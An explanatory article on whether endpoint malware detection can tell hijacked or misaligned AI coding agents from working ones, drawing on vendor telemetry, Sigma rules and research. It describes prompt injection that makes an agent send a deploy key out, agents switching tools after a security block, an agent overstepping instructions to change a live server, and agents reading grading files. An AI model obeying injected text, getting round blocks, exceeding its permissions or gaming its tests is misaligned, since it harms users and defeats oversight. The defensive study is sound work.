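# Can endpoint malware detection tell a hijacked AI agent from a working one?

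## What does endpoint detection watch, and what is a hijacked agent?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software for endpoints, which are computers such as laptops and servers. It records activity on each machine, raises an alert when the activity resembles an attack, and lets defenders respond. Vendors often bundle it with antivirus software.

AI agents now work on the same machines. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. It opens files, runs commands, downloads packages and edits code for its user. Intruders do these things too, so an agent that an outsider controls, or one that goes wrong on its own, may leave much the same record on the machine as an agent doing its job.

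### From known files to suspicious behaviour

Antivirus software began by comparing files with a list of known malware. An analyst studies a piece of malware, extracts a signature (a fingerprint of the whole file, or a sequence of bytes unique to it) and sends it to every customer. The customer's antivirus program then checks each file against the collected signatures. This method is fast and rarely wrong about files on the list, but it can't identify malware that nobody has analysed yet.

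Behavioural detection evaluates a program by what it does while running. Microsoft says its Defender antivirus uses signatures to identify known malware patterns, and behaviour monitoring to follow processes (running programs) and file activity as they happen.

Microsoft's *What is behavioral blocking and containment?* describes a January 2020 case in which Defender first detected a new variant of Juicy Potato, a well-known hacking tool, by its behaviour. Defender raised an alert because something on a customer's machine appeared to be acquiring higher privileges. Minutes later, analysis confirmed that the file was malicious, and Defender stopped the process and went on to block further copies. Analysing the file would not provide that confirmation if an outsider hijacked an agent through text alone, because the agent's program file would still be the one its maker shipped.

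Human attackers had already created the same difficulty by using the powerful administrative tools that come with operating systems, which reduces their need to bring malware. Defenders call this living off the land. CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains that file checks fail against it because the tools are already installed, administrators use them legitimately, and their fingerprints and digital signatures are genuine. The guide advises organisations to establish baselines of normal activity and look for departures from them. It also says that even organisations with mature defences find it hard to tell malicious use from legitimate use. Vulnerability scanners and automated management accounts make this harder because their normal operation often involves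 privileged actions that look suspicious.

Most intrusions that one large vendor detects now involve no malware. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of the company's detections in 2025 were malware-free, up from 51 per cent in 2020.

EDR still checks files, using reputation scores. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes Broadcom's EDR system, Carbon Black, in which a reputation lookup compares a running program, and the program that started it, with a store of known processes and malware signatures. *Carbon Filter* adds that such lookups work poorly against living-off-the-land attacks. PowerShell, the scripting tool that comes with Windows, has the same good reputation whoever is using it.

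### One event, from sensor to analyst

An EDR product has a sensor on the endpoint. Vendors and standards bodies often call it the "host agent", a term unrelated to AI. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), a set of US government requirements for certifying such products, requires them to collect at least logins, process creation, the code libraries that processes load, the names of files created, and basic facts about the operating system. It does not require them to record file reads or network connections, although stealing a password file mainly involves those two actions.

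Vendors may collect more than the minimum. Microsoft says Defender gathers data including network activity, changes to files and settings, and information from deep inside the operating system, and stores it for six months. Microsoft also warns that Defender is not meant to log every operation on a machine, and that its sensor limits how often it records identical events.

The stream of recorded events is called telemetry. When PowerShell starts certutil, a Windows utility for handling certificates, the sensor records the new program's location and command line, the user account, the time, and the program that started it. In Carbon Black, as Oliver and colleagues describe it, the sensor sends this record to the vendor's servers, where an engine compares it with behavioural rules written by experts. Nearly all records match no rule, and the system handles about 1,500 events for every alert.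 When a rule does match, the system adds context such as reputation, applies preset filters to remove or group alerts, and passes on what remains. The sensor kills any process already known to be malicious.

Other alerts go to analysts in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews and investigates them. NIAP requires the product to show a severity and a timeline with each incident, and to let an analyst terminate a process or quarantine the machine or the malicious file. Defender groups related alerts into "incidents" so that analysts can read them together.

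An EDR product can record an attack step in its telemetry without raising an alarm. MITRE, a US non-profit that stages imitation attacks to test these products, reports telemetry records and detections separately. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses several years of MITRE's results. In an exercise modelled on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of 174 attack steps but raised no alarm for 88 of those 152.

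Each process record names a parent, so the records form a process tree showing which program started which. Some links in the tree are suspicious in themselves. The security company Elastic has a rule called *Suspicious MS Office Child Process*, which detects an Office program such as Word starting a type of program that attackers favour. People use Word to write documents, so a command shell started by Word may mean that a malicious document has run code.

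Longer chains of steps carry more information. Shen and colleagues argue that defenders can use the connections between steps to link a step that looks innocent alone to an attack, and to clear harmless activity. But Oliver and colleagues found that such methods typically need tens of seconds or more per alert, while their customers' machines produce about 900 alerts a second.

### What a rule contains

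Sigma is an open text format for detection rules. Software must translate a Sigma rule into the query language of the customer's log system before it can run. Sigma's public repository holds more than 3,000 rules. *Windows Shell/Scripting Processes Spawning Suspicious Programs* (Roth and Shelton, 2018) is a good example because it concerns a single link in the process tree. Its working parts are as follows.

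| Part of the rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| `category: process_creation` and `product: windows` | Restricts the rule to records of programs starting on Windows |
| `ParentImage` | Lists eight possible parents, among them PowerShell and other programs that run scripts |
| `# - '\cmd.exe'` | Would have added the ordinary Windows command prompt as a ninth parent; the `#` switches the line off, and a note gives the reason: "too many false positives" |
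| `Image` | Lists five possible children, among them certutil and the Windows task scheduler |
| Four blocks whose names begin with `filter_` | Describe harmless cases, such as a vulnerability scanner, Amazon's virtual desktops and Microsoft's software for managing company computers |
| `condition` | Raises an alert if the parent and the child are both on their lists and no filter applies |
| `falsepositives` | Warns the analyst about administrators' scripts and Microsoft's management software |
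| `level: high` | Sets the severity |

The rule covers every combination of a listed parent and a listed child, 40 pairings in all. The filters are exclusions, conditions that stop the rule from alerting.

This rule can use only the contents of one record: the locations of two programs, their command lines, and the folder they ran in. No field gives the reason for the command, so the rule matches whether PowerShell starts certutil for an administrator or an intruder. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of how Sigma rules change over the years, prints another certutil rule. That rule checks the command line instead of the parent program, and matches when certutil runs with the option that encodes a file. It has the same limitation, and its text warns that legitimate use will trigger it.

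Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also point out that an ordinary Sigma rule evaluates each record alone. Sigma has had separate correlation rules for combining events since August 2024.

Other rules detect a result, regardless of which program caused it. Oliver and colleagues give an example from Carbon Black that fires on any change to the scripts that Linux or macOS runs at start-up, where malware often hides to survive a reboot. An attacker can't evade such a rule by switching tools, but a legitimate installer that edits those scripts also triggers it.

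Most rules carry labels from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. A tactic is an aim, such as getting code to run, and a technique is a method of achieving it. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 edition for company networks. MITRE revises the catalogue over time. Roth and Shelton tagged their rule with the tactic Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026.

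The labels help an analyst see what an attacker would gain from a given action. They are weak evidence that an attacker is present, because much of the catalogue describes the misuse of legitimate programs, and Oliver and colleagues consider many of its techniques difficult or impossible to distinguish from normal activity. Rule authors assign the labels themselves, and according to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, no process checks them against what the rules match.

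### The agent loop and prompt injection

An AI agent works in a loop. The user makes a request, and the model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The agent program, which is ordinary software wrapped around the model, carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for its next response. OpenAI describes its coding agent Codex this way, and Anthropic describes its own agent, Claude Code, similarly. Anthropic writes that Claude Code can help with anything a user can do from the command line.

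In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), of the security company Sysdig, recorded the requests that three coding agents made to the operating system. In one session, the agent went through the loop five times in ten seconds, each time starting a short-lived shell to run a single command. The developer saw one reply, while the operating system registered 64 program starts, several outbound connections and a process tree several levels deep.

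Hernández and Lo Prete note that agents typically run with the full permissions of the user who launched them. An agent can open any file the user can, and the telemetry attributes its actions to the user's account. The agents they studied have permission prompts and sandboxes (limits on which files and commands an agent can use), but they say the agent's own code enforces these, so a manipulated agent may switch them off.

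Attackers usually manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as a comment in a code file, so that the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as text through the same channel, with no robust separation between instructions and data. An endpoint sensor cannot observe the injection itself, which happens in the model's computation. It can only record the consequences, such as an unexpected program start or a connection to a new address. Some newer products try to address this limitation with hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where outside software can inspect or block a prompt, a tool call or its result.

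An outsider can also tamper with a component the agent loads. Elastic's detection rule *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* refers to malicious "skills", which are add-ons from a public registry. These skills ran disguised download commands to try to steal cryptocurrency wallets and credentials.

### Three agents and one file

Some invented cases will fix the terms. A developer's laptop holds a file called `deploy.key`, which gives access to the company's web server.

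A working agent does what its user asked, within what it is allowed to do. When the developer tells it to publish the new version of the website, it reads `deploy.key`, connects to the company's server and uploads the pages.

An agent is hijacked when an outsider steers its actions. For example, the developer asks the agent to summarize the manual for some downloaded software, but someone has hidden an instruction in the manual to send `deploy.key` to an outside address. The agent reads `deploy.key` and sends it.

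A misaligned agent takes harmful or unauthorised actions without an outsider steering it. Suppose the developer asks the agent to repair a fault on the laptop's copy of the site and to leave the live server alone. The repair keeps failing, so the agent reads `deploy.key`, logs in to the live server and changes its settings. The term applies whatever the agent's motive, even if it oversteps only to finish the user's task.

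If the sensor logs file reads at all, it records the first step the same way in each case, as the agent's process opening `deploy.key` under the developer's account. The hijacked agent then connects to an unfamiliar address, which is a slight clue. The misaligned agent connects to the same server as the working one and uses the same key. A sentence in the developer's request makes its action wrong, but endpoint telemetry does not include the request.

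### How to count a detector's mistakes

Four measures describe how well a detector does. Suppose that one examines 10,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All sessions | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 9 of 10, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 100 of 9,990, or about 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 9 of 109, or about 8 per cent. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 10 of 10,000, or 0.1 per cent.

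The first two figures sound respectable, and yet eleven of every twelve alerts are false. The low base rate is responsible. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 100 of the 10,000 sessions were harmful instead of 10, the same detector would flag 90 harmful sessions and 99 harmless ones, and its precision would rise to about 48 per cent.

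The unit of counting matters as much, because a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per program start can flag far more harmless sessions than a rate of 1 per cent per session. The session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded had 64 program starts. If each harmless start had an independent 1 per cent chance of raising an alert, about 47 per cent of harmless sessions that size would raise at least one. This figure is only a rough guide, since real alerts are not independent and an agent that repeats a command will tend to set off the same rule again.

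Real base rates can be far lower than the one in the table. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or about two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. That percentage is the precision of the rules that raised the alerts, and it is the base rate for the analysts or second detector sorting them.

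## What does a working agent look like to an endpoint sensor?

Most published records of coding agents in endpoint telemetry come from companies that sell detection products. These companies can observe many customers' machines, but they choose which cases to describe, and their conclusions tend to suit their business. Hernández and Lo Prete use their recordings of three agents to introduce new rules for Sysdig's customers. Huntress' *Codex Red*, an account of one agent on a compromised Linux machine, argues for the value of human analysts, whom Huntress provides. The recorded events are still useful, but the companies' judgements of their importance deserve more caution.

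### A week of rule hits on Windows

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days of telemetry from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. The security company's behavioural engine has blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record it. The study looks at rules triggered by programs that an AI agent had started, directly or through other programs. It counts machines, not events, so an agent that repeated a blocked command fifty times on one laptop would add one to that rule's total.

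| Rank | Blocking rules | Silent rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential access, 56.2% | Evasion, 38.5% |
| 2 | Execution, 28.8% | Command and control, 34.0% |
| 3 | "Disrupt", 4.1% | Execution, 11.1% |

All of these categories except "Disrupt" correspond to ATT&CK tactics. Credential access means obtaining passwords and other secrets, evasion means avoiding detection, and command and control means communicating with machines that an intruder has taken over. Sophos says the silent hits came from agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing command lines of a kind that intruders also use.

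"Disrupt" covers blocks by a heightened mode of the company's product. Paul Murray of Sophos says the product enters this mode when it detects a "hands-on-keyboard" attack, in which a person works inside the network by hand, and then blocks actions that are usually harmless. In every such block Sophos examined, an agent was trying to run a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious. The study does not establish whether the agents themselves had triggered the mode.

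The two columns differ partly because the vendor writes blocking rules for actions it considers dangerous enough to stop, such as reading saved passwords. Credential access could therefore lead the first column even if agents read saved passwords far less often than they made network calls.

### What set the rules off

Four rules accounted for the blocked credential access. The one triggered most often, with 42.6 per cent of those hits, detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved credentials through the Data Protection API, the part of Windows that protects a user's stored secrets. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was controlling a browser using GStack, a widely used add-on pack for coding agents. The add-on started several programs in turn, and the last, PowerShell, decrypted the browser data.

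The pack's instructions suggest a legitimate reason, although a thief would want the same data. In gstack's *Setup Browser Cookies*, the user picks websites from a list and the agent imports the logged-in sessions for them so it can test pages that require a login. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but thinks the rule was right to fire, because PowerShell was doing exactly what the rule exists to stop. An alert that correctly matches its rule but comes from activity with a legitimate reason is called a benign trigger.

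In another case that looked worse, Claude Code shut down the running browser and then ran a Python script that accessed browser credential stores. It also listed the logins held in Windows Credential Manager. Its permission prompts were turned off, so nobody would have had to approve these steps. Sophos says that listing the logins would be enough by itself to get one of its analysts on a call. It asks whether the activity was malicious but doesn't answer.

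The purpose of a third action was also unclear. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to use PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder, whose contents run when the user logs in, and a rule blocked it. Intruders use this folder to keep their access after a reboot, and Sophos would not expect a coding agent to write there. The file's name pointed to an application called EZConvert, which the developer may have been building, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without seeing its contents.

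Sometimes the way an agent writes commands is enough to trigger a detection rule. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to detect malicious PowerShell lightly disguised with a text-formatting trick. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, and Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms from them.

### Switching tools after a block

OpenAI's Codex set off two more rules while trying to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site. It first used certutil, a Windows tool that can download files, and a rule blocked it. One second later Codex tried again with a different destination for the file, then tried several more variations. About ten minutes after the first attempt, it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that can download files, and a second rule blocked that too.

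Defenders used to take this kind of persistence as a sign of a person at the keyboard. Ordinary malware follows instructions written in advance, so it fails or repeats itself when it meets a block its author did not anticipate. A person can read the error, work out what went wrong and try something else. In 2020 Microsoft noted that attackers who ran ransomware attacks by hand explored a network and adapted to what they found, unlike self-spreading ransomware such as WannaCry. John Shier, an adviser at Sophos, told SC Media that highly skilled attackers prefer working by hand partly because they can react more quickly to unforeseen problems.

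A single certutil download might come from an administrator's old script, but a switch to a second tool right after the first was blocked suggested that somebody was reacting. Sophos still describes that switch as what separates an active adversary from "a dumb script". But the company says coding agents now switch tools routinely, because trying alternatives after a failure is part of what makes them useful for programming. Sophos gives one worked example and no figure for how often this happens.

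Switching methods after a block was never a perfect sign of a human operator. One intruder in the Huntress case used a script that tried five download methods in turn until one worked. A prepared list like this can look adaptive as long as its author guessed the obstacles correctly. An agent doesn't need the list, since its model can write a new attempt after each failure. An analyst who sees the switch can still infer that something is responding to the blocks, but not that it is a human.

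### Why the percentages are not false-positive rates

These examples show that agents doing apparently ordinary jobs can set off rules meant for intruders, but not how often this happens. Calculating a false-positive rate would require the number of machines that ran agents without setting off any rule, which Sophos does not report. If agents set off blocking rules on 70 machines in a week, the charts would look the same whether 100 machines or 100,000 had run agents, but the share of machines affected would be 70% in the first case and 0.07% in the second.

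Sophos does not give the number of affected machines either. The percentages for the three largest blocking categories match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73, and those for the four credential rules match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. These are the smallest totals that fit, but many larger ones would fit too, so the blocking charts may be based on a few dozen machines or on far more.

The study also does not compare agents with developers who work without them, some of whom presumably download installers with certutil too. It explains selected examples but does not sort all the hits into harmless and harmful. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, did sort a set of AI-related alerts from many companies, and classed 94.1 per cent as noise. The Hacker News (2026) called the Sophos data "a narrow window on one vendor's fleet". Sophos calls the study a "first-pass, short signal dump" and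 says that the shift in what its rules catch is not yet large.

### The same program, different behaviour

A sensor can handle a noisy program by learning what it normally does and raising an alert only when it departs from that. Hernández and Lo Prete explain that this is difficult with agents because conventional monitoring assumes that a program's code limits what the program will do. A coding agent has its user's full permissions, and the prompt, which changes with every interaction, determines which programs it starts and which files it opens. They argue that agents are in this respect closer to interactive users than to conventional programs.

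Even identifying an agent takes some work. Codex has its own executable, and Claude Code runs as a program packaged with Bun, a system for running JavaScript. But Google's Gemini CLI runs inside the machine's copy of Node.js, which other JavaScript programs share, so a sensor can't recognize it by the name of the running program. Hernández and Lo Prete had to map each agent's installation paths and its place in the process tree before they could write rules about it. Once a sensor has identified an agent, it still has many program starts to sort through. The pair's ten-second recording contains 64, an average of about 13 for each command the agent ran.

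Hernández and Lo Prete's rules cover four events: someone installs an agent, another program opens the agent's configuration folder, the agent reads sensitive files, or someone launches the agent with its safety controls switched off. The rules do not depend on a baseline of normal behaviour. Hernández and Lo Prete say they tuned them on production systems, but give no count of false alarms.

A university study has since measured how much an agent's behaviour varies. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran Codex on 77 tasks with three different models, three times per task and model. They recorded the commands it ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted. To compare two runs, they calculated what share of the run's commands each command made up, and did the same for files and hosts. If *p* and *q* are an item's shares in the two runs, then the similarity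 for commands, for example, is

similarity = Σ min(*p*, *q*) / Σ max(*p*, *q*),

where the sums cover every command that appears in either run. They then averaged the figures for commands, files and hosts. Two runs score 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they had nothing in common.

With one OpenAI model, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. Bühler and colleagues also assembled sets of three that mixed runs of two tasks with very different instructions, and these averaged 0.30. Each mixed set still contains two runs of the same task. If those two are as similar as usual, the similarity between runs of different tasks is only about 0.15. The agent program and the model stayed the same throughout, so these figures support the claim that the request, not the program, shapes what a sensor records. An average of 0.60 also means a baseline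 would have to allow for considerable variation even when the request doesn't change.

One task was to find invented references in a bibliography. All three runs with one of the models passed the tests. The agent never used the download tool curl in two of them, but in the third it used curl 32 times and searched Bing and DuckDuckGo after an earlier lookup gave unclear results. One step in that run made 35 connections to a reference database, though it appears in the agent's own log as a single piece of code.

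Agents also strayed from tasks they completed successfully. Bühler and colleagues took the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed, and two of the researchers independently looked for activity unrelated to the task. They found it in 16 combinations, or 18 per cent. The agent contacted services the task didn't call for in eight, explored the surrounding system in five and read the files used to grade it in six, with some overlap. The rate depended heavily on the model, from 2 of 40 combinations with OpenAI's to 11 of 27 with DeepSeek's. Reading the grading files is arguably cheating, so not all of these were working agents in the strict sense. The others are a problem for any detector that treats unexplained activity as a warning, because an agent can do unrelated things and still complete the job its user wanted.

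The same researchers also ran a more controlled test, in which Codex did five tasks, five times each, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one). Their rules prohibited reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's work folder, running programs from untrusted locations and connecting to hosts that were not on an approved list. None of the 25 harmless runs raised an alert. When the researchers added malicious instructions to the agent's skills, the agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those. In the other four, the agent changed a project's settings inside its work folder, where the rules allowed changes.

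This result probably owes a lot to the setting. A virtual machine prepared for one task is unlikely to hold a browser full of saved passwords, and the researchers could list in advance the hosts that the agent needed. The sample is also small. Even rules that raise false alerts on about 11 per cent of runs would have a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 25 independent runs, and these runs were not independent because they repeated the same five tasks. Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on only those five tasks, not on the 77 in which they had seen agents wander.

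### A Mac with two explanations

A developer's own machine has no such boundaries, and an investigation there can end without an answer. Elastic traced the activity on one Mac from 20 to 23 July 2026. On the first day, Elastic's product flagged VPN and tunnel software as malicious. (A tunnel gives a service on a private computer a public web address.) On the second day, a Python script connected to what seems to have been an analytics service. On the third day, coding agents began starting many more programs than before.

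The main activity came on 23 July, in a Claude Code session with settings that reduced permission prompts. Shells under Claude Code repeatedly contacted a login page at a temporary public address until it responded, then logged in with a username and password and fetched spending and advertising figures. The session also opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet. Finally, it installed LaunchAgents, which are settings that make macOS start programs automatically, to keep the tunnels running and check on them every minute.

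Elastic considers this telemetry consistent with either an intruder or a developer's agent, and does not choose between them. The repeated contact resembles malware checking in with its operator, the password went to an anonymous address, and the LaunchAgents would restore access after a reboot. A Russian status message in the scripts could also lead an analyst to suspect a foreign attacker. But a developer might equally have asked the agent to put a private advertising dashboard online, test the login and keep the link working. Reputation lists don't show which it was, because developers and intruders use the same free tunnel services.

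No single rule matched the whole sequence. Separate rules flagged the network connections, the LaunchAgents and a search for running processes, and an analyst had to connect the alerts. Elastic recommends treating such alerts as severe whether or not the agent was hijacked, because a developer who does this with good intentions still exposes an internal application to the internet.

In another record from the same Mac, a rule that tracks programs started by AI tools matched a command that printed Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store. A thief could use the same command, but Elastic notes that Claude Code's documentation describes this access as expected behaviour.

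Huntress solved a similar problem in March 2026. A developer was using Codex to build two web applications on a Linux machine and told it that the fans were loud. Codex suggested limiting the processor's speed, which quietened them, but the actual cause was a hidden program mining cryptocurrency for an intruder. The developer later installed Huntress's EDR software, which raised alerts on both the intruders' commands and Codex's. One of the Codex commands only checked whether one of the developer's applications was responding, but an intruder looking for services to attack might have run a very similar command.

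The developer then asked Codex to investigate and clean up the machine, which made its activity look even more like the intruders'. Codex killed a cryptocurrency miner to remove the infection, while one of the intruders installed a script to kill rival miners. Huntress analysts identified Codex's commands by matching its chat and session logs, which contained the developer's requests, to the telemetry by time. They describe this work as time-consuming but essential for telling Codex from the intruders.

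## Can behaviour alone separate the two, even in principle?

Elastic could not decide whether the activity on its customer's Mac came from an intruder or from a developer's agent. A better sensor might have settled the question, or the telemetry might not have contained the answer. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) give a short argument that no detector can tell certain pairs of programs apart by behaviour alone. Their paper is about how a company can find AI agents that employees run without approval, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to hijacked agents.

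### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis describe what an observer can record about a running program *p* as a pair:

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*)).

The identity *ι* contains every string that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, a package or the host at the other end of a connection. The behaviour *β* contains everything else, including the shape of the process tree, the files touched, and the number, timing and volume of connections. Names like `python.exe` count as behaviour because they show what kind of program is running, not whose product it is.

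Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). A detector that reads only behaviour is a function *f* of *β*, so it gives the same result for both, *f*(*β*(*a*)) = *f*(*β*(*b*)). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector must either miss *a* or falsely flag *b*.

This statement is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say. Its importance depends on whether twins exist outside the definition, and they are easy to make. For example, suppose a script keeps a connection open to a model service and passes commands to a shell. If it connects to some other web service instead, such as an index of software packages, it becomes an ordinary automation script that behaves the same way.

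Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a real model service and sent harmless commands to a shell. The agents used invalid keys, so no model replied. Canale and Soulis compared them with nine harmless workloads. Three were twins, which ran the agents' own scripts against the Python package index, the npm package registry and a Microsoft service. Five were routine developer jobs, and the last was a script that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools. The researchers also ran three AI components that were not full agents, such as a program that queries a model but has no tools, and scored them separately.

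They compared two behavioural rules with their own program, Agent Detector. The narrow rule flagged any program that runs scripts, such as Python, if it had a connection on the usual port for encrypted web traffic and a shell among its descendant processes. The broad rule applied the same two conditions to any program. Agent Detector also checks for shells, but only after other evidence, usually the remote service's name or address, has linked the program to a language model. The table gives the majority result of five runs with an ordinary user's rights.

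| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other harmless workloads flagged, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Canale and Soulis built the twins to match, so the results in the twins column were almost inevitable. The other false alarm is more informative because it came from `npm install`, a command that developers run all the time. On the same laptop, the broad rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and the Windows desktop program, Explorer.

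Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as its authors acknowledge. They had corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed on these same workloads, and it caught two of the agents in only three of five runs. It also missed a separate test agent that reached its model through an intermediary not on the program's list. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for precision overlap, at 0.39 to 0.91 for the narrow rule and 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector.

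The two behavioural rules are also very simple. Canale and Soulis point out that a language model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and that an agent tends to run its next command just after the reply ends. Both patterns count as behaviour under Canale and Soulis's definition, and a detector that measured them might separate real agents from real automation. The argument rules this out only when the agent and the automation behave identically.

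### One agent, two reasons

Agent Detector is designed to find agents. Canale and Soulis explicitly leave aside what the agents are asked to do, and they assume that an agent's actions are the ones its user requested. That assumption fails for a hijacked agent. The evidence used to identify agents also doesn't help distinguish a hijacked agent from a working one, because both can be the same program from the same publisher, connected to the same model service. Agent Detector would correctly report both as the same agent.

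The names of the hosts that an agent contacts are part of the identity, and these may still differ, because a thief's server is usually one the company has never dealt with. But this clue disappears when both agents send data to the same place, as in the following hypothetical case.

A company is considering a contractor to run its website. The contractor has sent handover notes that include an address for uploading files. The developer's laptop again holds `deploy.key`, the key to the web server.

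- **Requested.** The company hires the contractor. The developer tells the agent to send `deploy.key` to the upload address in the notes. The agent reads the notes, opens the key and uploads it.
- **Injected.** The company has not decided yet. The developer asks the agent for a summary of the notes, which contain a hidden instruction to send `deploy.key` to the upload address. The agent reads the notes, opens the key and uploads it.

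An endpoint sensor can record the same programs, files, host and order of events in a requested run and an injected one. Any detector that reads only this footprint must then give both runs the same verdict, even if it reads identity as well as behaviour. The runs differ in whether the developer or somebody else decided to hand over the key.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put this in general terms. They define the context of an action as the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, its memory, the state of the systems around it, the sources whose identity the system has verified, and the permissions between sources. Two runs can produce an identical action and differ only in context, and the context then determines whether the action is a violation. For an action to be secure in their framework, four conditions must hold together:

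- the agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised;
- the action serves that objective;
- the instruction came from a verified source;
- the flow of information respects the permissions.

The injected upload fails at least two of these conditions, because sending a key does not help produce a summary and the instruction came from the contractor's notes. A misaligned agent can satisfy the condition about sources, since no outsider instructs it, and still do something the user never authorised. Endpoint telemetry records some of the agent's earlier steps and some of the system's state, but not the user's request. Even with the request, someone must work out which piece of text caused an action. Siu and colleagues say this has to be inferred from a neural network's workings, and that perfect methods for doing so may not exist.

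### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in the system directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

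Every check worked as designed, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission to write in the directory, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy considers having the compiler refuse to write to the billing file, but objects that the directory held other sensitive files and that somebody might have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Checking for the directory's name would not work either, because some users could have a legitimate reason to put output there.

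Hardy proposes replacing file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

The hijacked agent in the example is also a confused deputy. It has the developer's permission to read the key but uses that permission for someone else. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of permissions in multi-agent systems, describes the threat this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

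Hardy's remedy is hard to apply to language models. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. A language model receives the developer's request and the contractor's notes as one run of text. For this reason, David C (2025) calls such models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises designers to limit the damage a manipulated model can do. He also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all the model's inputs and outputs.

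### What can still give a hijacked agent away

Hernández and Lo Prete stress that a manipulated agent still needs the operating system to read files, start programs and open connections, however cleverly the attacker worded the injection. The theft of a key therefore leaves a record somewhere, but that record does not necessarily differ from the record of an authorised transfer.

How much an analyst can learn from a session's footprint depends on how often working agents leave the same one. The earlier formula for precision applies here, with a given footprint in place of an alert. If hijacked and working sessions leave the footprint equally often, precision equals the base rate, and the analyst learns nothing from it. If one session in a thousand is hijacked and hijacked sessions leave the footprint 50 times as often as working ones, precision is about 5 per cent. If working sessions never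 leave it, every session with the footprint is hijacked.

Defenders can try to make a hijacked agent behave differently from a working one by planting decoys that no legitimate task requires. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent fake tools and fake credentials, and treats any use of them as a sign of compromise. In more than 6,800 test runs, it caught between 90.7 and 100 per cent of successful attacks on commercial models. It detected only 25.8 to 36.5 per cent of all attempted attacks, largely because the models refused most of the injected instructions, which left no compromise to detect. A decoy works only if the hijacked agent uses it. The contractor's hidden instruction named the real key, so the agent would not have used a fake one beside it.

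The order of events can help reveal a hijack when the work follows a fixed routine. *TraceAegis* (2025) reports a test attack at a technology company on an agent that normally completed five stages in the same order. A planted file made the agent swap the last two stages and use a script in place of an ordinary web address, and the detector caught both changes. Coding agents rarely have such a routine. In the Codex experiments by Bühler and colleagues, even repeated runs of one task differed considerably.

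Detectors that look for attack patterns over time have performed poorly so far. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that an earlier detector of this kind wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of benign data.

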